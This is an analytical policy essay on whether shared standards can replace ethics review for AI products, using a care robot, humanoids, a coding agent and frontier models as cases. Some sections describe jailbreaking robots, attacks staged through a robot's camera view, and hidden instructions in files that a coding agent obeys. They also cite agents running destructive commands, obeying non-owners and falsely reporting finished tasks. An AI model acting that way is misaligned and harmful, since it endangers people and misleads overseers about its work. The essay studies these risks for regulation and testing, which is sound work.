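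This comparison overstates how often applicants miss issues, because it leaves out 3,546 proposals that raised no issues or had already dealt with theirs adequately. The experts may also have flagged some minor points. Even so, the applicants had the list of categories and still left out many issues the experts thought relevant. A robot maker with a good checklist could similarly address collisions carefully but overlook loneliness.

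### Triage in research ethics

US research ethics rules require less than full review for some low-risk studies. They exempt some defined categories, such as many anonymous surveys, from most requirements. For certain other minimal-risk studies, one experienced reviewer can approve the research without a meeting of the full institutional review board (IRB), the committee that protects research participants.

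Horizon 2020's ethics review also worked in stages. At the European Research Council, one of the funders, staff first looked at proposals with no obvious ethical issues and decided which ones needed screening. Two or more outside experts did the screening and sent serious or complex cases on to a full assessment. Research with human embryos went to full assessment automatically. Of the proposals selected for funding, 42% raised no issue or got clearance without conditions. Experts had read many of these proposals before clearing them, so the figure doesn't show that 42% of AI products could skip review.

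A shared standard for robots could work in a similar way. One person could quickly review a product that met the defaults, unless it matched an item on a short list that triggered a full review. The list might include putting cameras in bedrooms, serving users who can't consent, and replacing visits from human carers. The home-care robot would need a full review, and a robot lawnmower probably wouldn't. A committee could write this list without answering the difficult questions, since it is easier to agree that a bedroom camera needs discussion than to agree on whether to allow it.

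Triage works badly if the categories leave out important harms. Under US rules, IRBs should leave aside what might happen in the long run when people use a study's findings, as Bernstein, Levi and colleagues point out in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). An IRB could approve a trial of the home-care robot with ten volunteers without asking what would happen to older people if every agency bought one. Many IRBs also decline to review AI research that doesn't directly involve human subjects. A triage scheme that copied these rules could quickly clear the products with the largest effects on society.

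### What the Stanford board changed

Stanford created its board to cover the harms to society that IRBs leave out. Researchers submit a statement describing their project's risks and how they will reduce them. At least two panellists from different fields read it, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. The researchers may then have to answer questions or change their plans before they receive funding.

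In its first year, the board reviewed 41 proposals. It required a response from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones. Three of those 10 had to respond more than once. The board eventually supported all 41 because it judged that they had suitable plans for dealing with their risks.

One of the large projects was developing AI tutors. The panel noticed that a tutor trained to keep students engaged for a long time might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect students from poorer families, who drop out more often. A standard test for bias might have caught this later, if the testers had thought to compare drop-out rates. The panel raised the problem before the researchers had built anything, and the researchers agreed to work with experts on educational equity. In response to a question about teachers' jobs, they also committed to designing the tutor for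 use with a teacher in the room.

Of the lead researchers on the 35 small projects, 23 answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The 58% figure is uncertain because so few people answered. CASBS's *Ethics and Society Review*, a page from the Stanford centre that runs the board, gives a range of 37% to 77%. Bernstein and colleagues add that a few researchers had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to it. The survey is reasonable evidence that review changes research plans, but not that the changes prevented any harm, because nobody compared these projects with similar ones that had no review.

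Case-by-case review can also produce guidance for later cases. One team planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised that somebody could use its tool to develop poisons. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to its review board. The board then developed a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine, which other teams can use. If standards replaced all such reviews, the committees that write the standards would lose a good source of material for updating them.

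Panels also have weaknesses. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and recommends reviewing studies afterwards as well. After six months with the home-care robot, a second review could check whether the daughter had started to visit less often, which no panel could know in advance.

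### What the existing ethics standards do

Four published standards deal directly with ethics review or impact assessment. Of these, only BS 8611 replaces any of the reviewers' work, and only part of it.

| Standard | What it provides | Effect on ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | A list of ethical hazards of robots, with advice on each | Replaces part of the search for hazards |
| IEEE 7000 | A process for finding out what people value and designing for it | Organises the review |
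| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system | Organises the review |
| EN 18274 | The competences an AI ethicist should have | Helps companies choose reviewers |

The first edition of BS 8611, a British guide from 2016, lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of employment (Winfield and Winkle, 2020, *RoboTed*). It counts psychological, social and environmental damage as ethical harm, so its definition of harm is much broader than Guide 51's. BSI (2023) revised the guide to make ethical risks easier to identify.

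Winfield and Winkle tried this kind of assessment on an imaginary robot teddy bear that tells stories and lets parents watch and speak to their child through it. They thought parents might come to rely on this child-minding function, and considered the risk great enough to suggest removing the function. They also found hazards that BS 8611 did not list, such as weak security and the lack of a data log for investigating accidents.

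The home-care robot has almost the same function, and the daughter could come to rely on it in the same way. Yet removing it might be a mistake, because her father may prefer being checked on occasionally through the camera to moving into a care home, and he can say so much better than a small child could. BS 8611 could help the agency notice the danger of over-reliance, but the right response depends on the family.

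IEEE 7000 provides a step-by-step method that combines innovation management and risk management with system and software engineering (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022, *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*). A robot maker might ask clients, relatives and carers what matters to them, rank the answers, and turn "privacy" into a requirement that the camera stays off in the bathroom unless the robot hears a fall. Another maker could follow the same steps, rank safety above privacy and leave the camera on. An auditor could confirm that both had followed the process, but would have no obvious way to decide which robot was more ethical. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) identifies this difficulty of measurement as a challenge for the method.

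ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. The agency might consider who would come into contact with the robot, how they could benefit, and how somebody could misuse it. The agency could reuse the assessment's headings for its next product but would have to write new answers.

EN 18274 covers the people who carry out ethics reviews. A draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), includes competences in impact assessment, ethics-based auditing, ethical reasoning and ethical mediation, and relates the standard to IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42005. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), gives 17 August 2026 as the date the final version took effect in Estonia, and lists no EU law that the standard supports.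 A company therefore shouldn't expect a presumption of conformity from hiring a qualified ethicist. EN 18274 would also have little purpose if other standards were about to replace ethicists.

Standards on logging, transparency and human oversight could replace more of the review, because they cover most of the defaults for the home-care robot. The European versions of all three were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

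### Should standards bodies settle value questions?

A committee could go further and set an acceptable error rate for fall detectors. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* that standards bodies shouldn't settle such "hard normative questions". Answering one means choosing an interpretation of a value such as fairness, or a trade-off between people's interests. Technical experts write most standards and the public has little say, so a committee lacks the authority to make these choices for everyone.

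Laux and colleagues also doubt that committees would agree. The European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI worked on ethics guidelines for nine months without agreeing on any uses to rule out. ISO considered a certifiable standard on social responsibility, but its advisers said ISO lacked the legitimacy to set social obligations. The result, ISO 26000, is a guide that companies can't use for certification. ISO/IEC chose not to define fairness in its report on bias in AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide how good its data must be.

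Laux and colleagues warn that if European standards left ethical questions to providers, certificates could give a false sense of safety, because customers might assume that someone other than the provider had settled those questions. EN 18286, the only harmonised AI standard so far, is fairly close to what the researchers expected, since it mostly covers how a company works.

Their alternative is "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would require a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, and people closer to the use would decide what is acceptable. They could include buyers, affected individuals, civil society groups, courts and regulators. The maker of the home-care robot might have to publish the missed falls and false alarms at each setting, with separate figures for wheelchair users, and explain how it chose the factory setting. The agency and its clients could then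 choose for themselves.

The best reply is that disclosure often leaves the choice to people who are badly placed to make it. The daughter may not know what to do with a table of error rates, and a small agency might simply keep the factory setting, which would leave the decision with the maker. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) warned that if standards leave value questions open, developers and providers will decide them. But it also denied that standards bodies legitimately represent society, so it doesn't support letting them decide instead. Laux and colleagues themselves worry that local users will be blamed when AI fails, even though those users had little influence on its design. Their proposal would give users better information, but it would also have them make more decisions for which they could be blamed.

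Standards committees also make value choices. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out that even technical safety standards involve choices about acceptable risk. The limits on how hard a collaborative robot may hit somebody depend on a judgement about how much pain is acceptable at work. Few people would want each factory to set its own limit from the medical data, and workers are probably safer with a shared one.

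The case for shared limits is good for familiar physical harms but weaker for rights such as privacy. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that technical standards can't certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context. A fall detector involves both kinds of harm. A broken hip is bad in any home, but people differ in how much privacy and sleep they would give up to get help sooner.

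A minimum requirement could deal with part of the problem. A health regulator, which answers to an elected government, could set the maximum share of falls a detector may miss. A standards committee would write the test, and clients could choose a more sensitive setting. This would protect a client whose agency never read the maker's disclosures. But the minimum would have to be acceptable in every home, so it would probably be quite loose, and the agency would still have to help each client choose a setting.

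Ethics reviews are also partly reusable. A local council that pays for home care could review the robot once for all clients who live alone and can make their own decisions. It would then separately consider anyone who didn't fit that description, such as a client with dementia. This would be safer than reusing one judgement for every robot in Europe, because the council would know the robot, the agency and roughly what the clients need. The council would have to review the robot again if the maker added an important function, such as handing out medicine instead of only reminding people to take it.

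## Where do shared standards fail for new kinds of system?

A shared standard can fail for a new kind of system in four ways. The system may lack the usual safe state, as a balancing robot does. The standard may leave out an important hazard, as with a care-home robot that follows spoken instructions. Its tests may give unstable results, as with a coding agent. Or nobody may have agreed how much risk to accept, as with a frontier model. A baseline can still require makers to look for new hazards and to argue that their product is safe enough, but that leaves most of the safety work to each maker.

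### A robot that falls without power

The emergency stop on most factory machines cuts the power. An industrial arm then brakes and stays where it is, so engineers treat "no power" as its safe state. This is convenient because designers can wire it so that a broken cable or a crashed computer also cuts the power.

A humanoid robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, and it topples without power. If a 70 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres as it falls, the fall releases about 550 joules (70 × 9.8 × 0.8). The force and stiffness values in ISO/TS 15066 for collaborative robots imply a limit of about 1.6 joules for a brief collision with a person's chest. Only part of the fall's energy would go into a person standing underneath, but even a hundredth of it would exceed that limit. According to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, engineers of such robots have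 to manage the momentum of the whole machine as well as stop its motors.

Agility Robotics, the American company that makes the humanoid Digit, ran into this problem early. According to its *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot could fall if it lost contact with the controller. Agility then built a safety computer into the robot and added a "category 1" stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. Agility still kept every robot behind barriers.

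Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is designed to work near people without barriers. It can stop or sit down when it detects somebody, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*).

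Sitting is a sensible safe state for a humanoid robot, because a robot near the floor can't fall far. But its battery, sensors, computer and leg motors all have to keep working until it is down. A conventional robot arm can be safe after parts like these fail, whereas a humanoid with a broken knee motor may fall no matter what command its safety computer sends.

People would need to keep further away from a robot that might topple while stopping. Under the simplest rule for collaborative robots, a robot that walks at 1 metre per second and takes 1 second to stop must begin stopping at least 1 metre from a person. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall and might topple, the distance grows to about 2.7 metres, or more if it is holding a box. A warehouse could perhaps leave that much room in a wide aisle, but not at a workbench the robot shares with a person.

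Rules for other mobile robots don't solve this either. Agility's Melonee Wise pointed out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) that those robots stay safe mainly by never touching anything, while a humanoid is useful because it touches things. Wise also said that no humanoid was then safe enough to share a space with people. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) has a chapter on stability, which the group considered the main safety problem, according to MIT Technology Review. Prather notes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the group also called for new tests of how robots fall.

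### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. The proposal, reproduced in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, explains why existing standards were not enough: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces. ISO's new draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots.

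ISO 25785-1 would apply to industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance and that, according to ISO, "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. The standard would not cover robots that people ride, wear or steer continuously, or any robot outside an industrial workplace. It would therefore not cover a humanoid in a care home, even though a fall there could do more harm. A second part would cover installing the industrial robots for particular tasks.

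The text is a committee draft, so ISO's members still have to vote on it. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of work to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. Until then, makers of robots already on sale have to define a safe state themselves.

Agility and its competitor Boston Dynamics help lead the American work on the draft. They know more than most people about how these robots fail, but they could favour rules that suit their own designs. For example, a requirement to sit down might work for Agility's Digit but be useless for a four-legged robot or one that balances on wheels. Novanta, another participant, says the group wants to specify safe outcomes and let makers choose how to reach them. This should reduce the problem, although it is much harder to test whether a robot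 will avoid falling on anyone than whether it sits down within two seconds.

China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They include a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). That is a severe restriction for a humanoid. One ran a half-marathon in Beijing this year in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, or almost 7 metres per second, though on a pre-mapped track and in its own lane, according to Barez's *AI robots can go rogue* (2026).

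Many of the other Chinese figures concern ability more than safety. A robot should be able to walk at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground and grasp rigid objects in at least 90% of attempts. The speed limit reduces the force of a collision but does little about falls, since a robot that topples from a standstill still lands with its full weight. In December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed mandatory standards for humanoids' mechanical and electrical safety, which could address falls.

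### A robot that obeys a notice on the wall

A robot that gets its instructions through a language model and its cameras can do something dangerous while staying within every limit on speed and force.

Suppose the robot that fetches things for care-home residents can also make tea.

| What happens | Do limits on speed and force help? | What else the maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot bumps into a resident | Yes | Limits low enough for frail people |
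| It pours boiling water while a hand is over the cup | No | A way to recognise the hand and stop pouring |
| It leaves a full cup at the edge of a table | No | A rule about where to put things, and a test of that rule |
| It reads a notice and takes a resident's tablets to another room | No | A restriction on whose instructions it follows |

*What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, uses the example of a robot pouring hot water. "Pour the water" is almost always a reasonable request, and it becomes dangerous only because of what is in the room. A chatbot can refuse nearly every request for instructions on building a bomb, and a standard could list such requests as forbidden. A similar list for robots would miss most accidents like the one with hot water.

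Somebody could also misdirect the robot on purpose. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants can be vulnerable to "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. In those studies, attackers could make machines collide with people. When a model combines vision and language, an attacker might instead arrange a scene that leads it to act dangerously. A filter that checks only the text or only the picture could miss this.

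A robot may leave a cup at the edge of a table even when no attacker is involved. Perlo and colleagues give the similar example of a humanoid robot that doesn't understand why it shouldn't put a full glass of milk on a tilted table. They also warn that a model trained in simulation may behave differently in a real room.

Google DeepMind tested this kind of understanding with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0, based partly on real injury reports. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) summarises the results. When models had to consider the robot's physical limits, physics and what they could see, every model broke the safety constraints at least 30% of the time. They did worse with video than with text, and the small models that could run on a robot did worse than large ones. Extra training on safety reasoning improved the results considerably,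 so newer models may do much better. But a robot that has passed every test of its brakes and motors could still break these safety constraints.

Odinokov and Yavorskiy, who work for a robot safety company, propose a way to turn such hazards into rules. The developer lists everything that needs protection, then how each could be harmed, and then specific accidents. In their example, a humanoid working in a kindergarten puts a can near the edge of a table, a child bumps the table, and the can falls. The rule is to place objects at least 10 cm from the edge. The developer generates thousands of simulated scenes with different tables, cans and lighting, labels each one safe or unsafe, and trains the robot to tell them apart.

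The rule makes one hazard easy to check, and another kindergarten could reuse it. But the example is an illustration, and the paper doesn't explain why the distance should be 10 cm instead of 20. The rule also wouldn't cover a hot drink in the middle of a low table, within a toddler's easy reach, so the developer would have to think of that accident separately.

ISO 12100 requires designers to identify every significant hazard, so a careful maker would consider misleading notices. But the standard gives no test or limit for them. The maker also has less research to draw on than for physical hazards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

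Committees can add unfamiliar hazards to a standard once people have noticed them. The Chinese ministry's proposals include a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids, which Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. Robots would have to keep reminding people that they are robots, ask before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that turns off their emotional mode. Makers could not design them to encourage emotional dependence, which few engineers would have listed as a robot hazard twenty years ago. The proposal was open for comment only from 3 to 9 December, and the standard still has to be written.

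### A coding agent that passes one test and fails the next

A test method is worth sharing only if different laboratories get roughly the same result from it. This is difficult with AI models because the same input can produce different outputs. A laboratory can reduce the variation by fixing the software version and the "seed", the number that determines the model's random choices. But Bisconti and Galisai point out that these fixed conditions often don't match real use, where server load changes and providers keep updating the model.

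For example, a company might sell a coding agent as an add-on for a programming tool. The agent reads files, installs software and runs commands. A laboratory wants to know whether the agent will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Suppose it does so 1% of the time, and each trial is independent.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A laboratory runs 100 trials | 37% chance of seeing no failures |
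| A laboratory runs 300 trials and sees no failures | It can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% |
| A laboratory wants the same confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 | It needs about 30,000 trials without a failure |
| An attacker makes 300 attempts | 95% chance that at least one succeeds |

One laboratory could therefore report a perfect score while another reported two failures, even though both followed the same method correctly. If the standard required a perfect score in 100 trials, the company could also repeat the test until the agent passed.

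Bisconti and Galisai propose counting a test as reproducible if the property it measures stays stable when testers vary the conditions in controlled ways, even if the outputs differ. One such property is the share of hidden instructions that the agent obeys. Laboratories would report the uncertainty of each result and how much it varied between runs and between computers. Providers would supply a ready-made test environment and list the functions and interactions that nobody had tested.

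This would probably settle most disagreements between laboratories, but it would not show how the agent copes with an attack that the testers hadn't included. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents that had email, lasting memory and command-line access. The agents ran destructive commands and obeyed people who weren't their owners. Some also reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise, so a test that relied on an agent's own report could pass an agent that had failed.

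The agent may also change after the test. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Planned adaptation.** The agent chooses among tools that the provider documented and tested. The original assessment still applies.
- **Continued learning.** The agent updates its model from users' data. If the provider didn't plan and assess this, the agent may need a new assessment.
- **Unplanned drift.** The agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or its memory gradually changes how it works. The provider may not even notice.

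One paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the requirements of the AI Act. Those requirements now apply from December 2027 at the earliest, so this is a coming problem more than a present ban. Providers could use the time to follow the paper's recommendations to save regular copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original test results, and reassess the agent if the difference becomes too large. This is a good rule for providers to share, but each would have to decide how large a difference should trigger a reassessment.

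Restrictions outside the model, like the online shop's refund limits, are easier to test because they don't depend on the model's behavior. But the coding agent has to be able to change code, and its changes could introduce a security flaw.

### No product standard for AI agents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products, covers software that a company sells as a separate product. It would cover the coding agent, although an agent that customers use only through a website may fall outside it. European standards bodies plan 41 standards to support the Act, of which 15 are general and 26 cover specific products, such as password managers, firewalls, routers and smart meters.

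Nannini and colleagues found that none of the 26 standards covers AI agents. The closest may be one for smart-home assistants. The group writing the standard for web browsers had agreed to exclude browsers with built-in AI agents, so adding an agent to an ordinary browser could mean the standard no longer covers it.

The coding agent's maker would have to use the general standards, which cover secure settings, access control, encryption and the handling of known flaws. These are all useful for an agent, but the standards don't cover hidden instructions, poisoned training data or an agent that gains extra access by combining its tools. A draft standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, deals with security threats specific to AI, but it supports the rules for high-risk systems, and most coding agents aren't high-risk.

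The timetable makes this worse, because 13 of the 14 general technical standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are not due until 30 October 2027, about six weeks before most of the Act's requirements apply on 11 December. Nannini and colleagues expect the Commission to take another six to twelve months to confirm the presumption of conformity. Makers of ordinary software may therefore have to prove compliance without a harmonised standard for a while. Makers of agents are in a worse position because no standard specific to agents is due.

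The gap also extends beyond cybersecurity. A secure agent could still misunderstand a request and delete the wrong files. According to Nannini and colleagues, no EU law requires the maker of an agent that is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product to show in advance that its normal operation won't harm people. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, so an injured person may be able to claim compensation afterwards. NIST's work on agents might eventually supply some of the missing tests, but it has so far focused on security and identity.

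### A frontier model without an agreed limit

Even a stable test of a known hazard is little use for deciding whether a system passes if nobody has agreed what result is acceptable. Frontier developers address this in their safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these frameworks with international risk management standards.

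Developers' frameworks are more specific about AI than the standards are. They name risks, set capability thresholds and specify when a developer must test a model again. But they often leave unclear what the developer means by risk, why it chose a particular threshold, and what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards explain how to justify such choices, but they are abstract and not designed for frontier AI, and committees update them too slowly.

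Suppose two developers test whether their models help beginners break into a computer network. In both tests, 2% of beginners succeed without the model and 8% succeed with it. Each developer follows its own framework, but one delays release because its threshold is "a significant increase in success", while the other releases its model because its threshold is "most beginners succeed".

It is hard to say which developer is right because the test measures only one of the numbers needed to estimate the risk. If 1,000 beginners a year attacked similar networks, the model would raise the number of successful attacks from 20 to 80. If only ten tried, it would add fewer than one a year. Honest experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred about the number of attackers. The developers would also need to know how closely the test network resembles real ones, how much damage an attack does, and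 how often the model's safeguards would stop one.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, although the EU's AI Office takes it into account when enforcing the law. For the most powerful models, it covers risk evaluation and safety testing. Each developer defines its own levels of risk and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code doesn't settle the matter, but it addresses one of the weaknesses that Ziosi and colleagues found, because developers have to give reasons that the AI Office can challenge.

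The EU has agreed on two numerical thresholds for these models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing use is fairly easy to measure, but the thresholds only determine who must follow the rules. Nannini and colleagues note that critics consider the one-third limit both too broad and too narrow.

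The code also covers only models, while the harmonised standards cover the systems that companies build from them. Even if the coding agent's maker chose a model whose developer follows the code in full, it would still know very little about what the agent might do with access to a customer's files.

The uncertainty of the science is a good argument against fixing a maximum risk in a shared standard now, because a bad number would mislead every developer at once. It is a weaker argument against agreeing on how to report results. If two developers both published "2% without the model, 8% with it" but made different decisions, outsiders could at least see that they had done so on the same evidence.

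### Can a baseline require a method for new hazards?

Supporters of shared standards can reply that a baseline doesn't need to anticipate every system. It could require each maker to analyse the hazards, justify the limits it sets, release the product in stages and monitor it afterwards. The maker would combine the results in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

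UL 4600, the autonomous vehicle standard that Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, requires developers to present a safety case covering a long list of topics, rather than meet a pass mark for driving. An independent assessor checks the case, and the developer must keep measuring whether its assumptions hold up on the road. The list makes known problems harder to overlook, and the open format lets developers address new ones.

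A safety case for the warehouse humanoid might contain claims like these.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects people in time | Tests with people who kneel, carry boxes or use wheelchairs | New lighting or uniforms |
| It can sit down before anyone comes within reach | Measured times with the heaviest load | A worn leg motor |
| If it does fall, nobody is close enough to be hit | Floor markings and records of how close people came | Workers who take a short cut |

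The table helps with the missing safe state because the maker has to define one and show that the robot can reach it. It also gives the buyer something to check. If workers start taking a short cut, the third claim no longer holds and the maker has to reassess the robot's safety, even though the robot hasn't changed.

The same approach would help with the coding agent. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to update the safety case whenever they retrain the model, change its data, or see the conditions of use change. They admit that assessors would need a common template and vocabulary before they could challenge its argument, and that developing these would take time and trials with many products.

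Agility's plans resemble a staged release. Its robots first worked behind barriers, Digit 5 is meant to share industrial spaces with trained workers, and the company hopes to reach shops, hospitals and eventually homes. Agility accepts that each step needs stronger evidence. By September 2026, its robots had logged more than 65,000 hours of work. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, we could only say with 95% confidence that the injury rate was below about one per 22,000 hours, or one every two and a half years of continuous work. Those hours are also hardly any evidence about what happens when people can walk up to the robot, because earlier models worked behind barriers.

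Somebody also has to decide when to move to the next stage. Agility lost $140 million in 2025 and has about $300 million in orders, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that its own evidence is sufficient. An independent assessor would help, but few people have much experience judging whether a humanoid is safe, and many of them work for the companies that make humanoids.

Staged release works best when early failures are small. A robot that stumbles in front of ten trained workers gives its maker a useful warning. But the first clear sign of harm from a frontier model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might be a catastrophe. The developer also can't withdraw the model if it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Developers of such models therefore need most of their evidence before release, when they know least about how people will use them.

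The reply is still a good one, because a humanoid's maker who had to write down what happens when the power fails would be much less likely to sell a robot that simply collapsed. But a shared standard could then set only the questions each maker must answer. The makers of the humanoid and the coding agent could follow the same clause on hazard analysis and have almost no hazards, tests or limits in common. Each would need an assessor who understood its product, and a badly reasoned safety case could satisfy the clause on paper.

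Later makers may be able to reuse some of the answers. If several makers of balancing robots had to show how far people must stay from a robot that might fall, a committee could compare their measurements and put a formula for the distance into ISO 25785-1. The next maker would then only need to measure its robot's height, load and stopping time.
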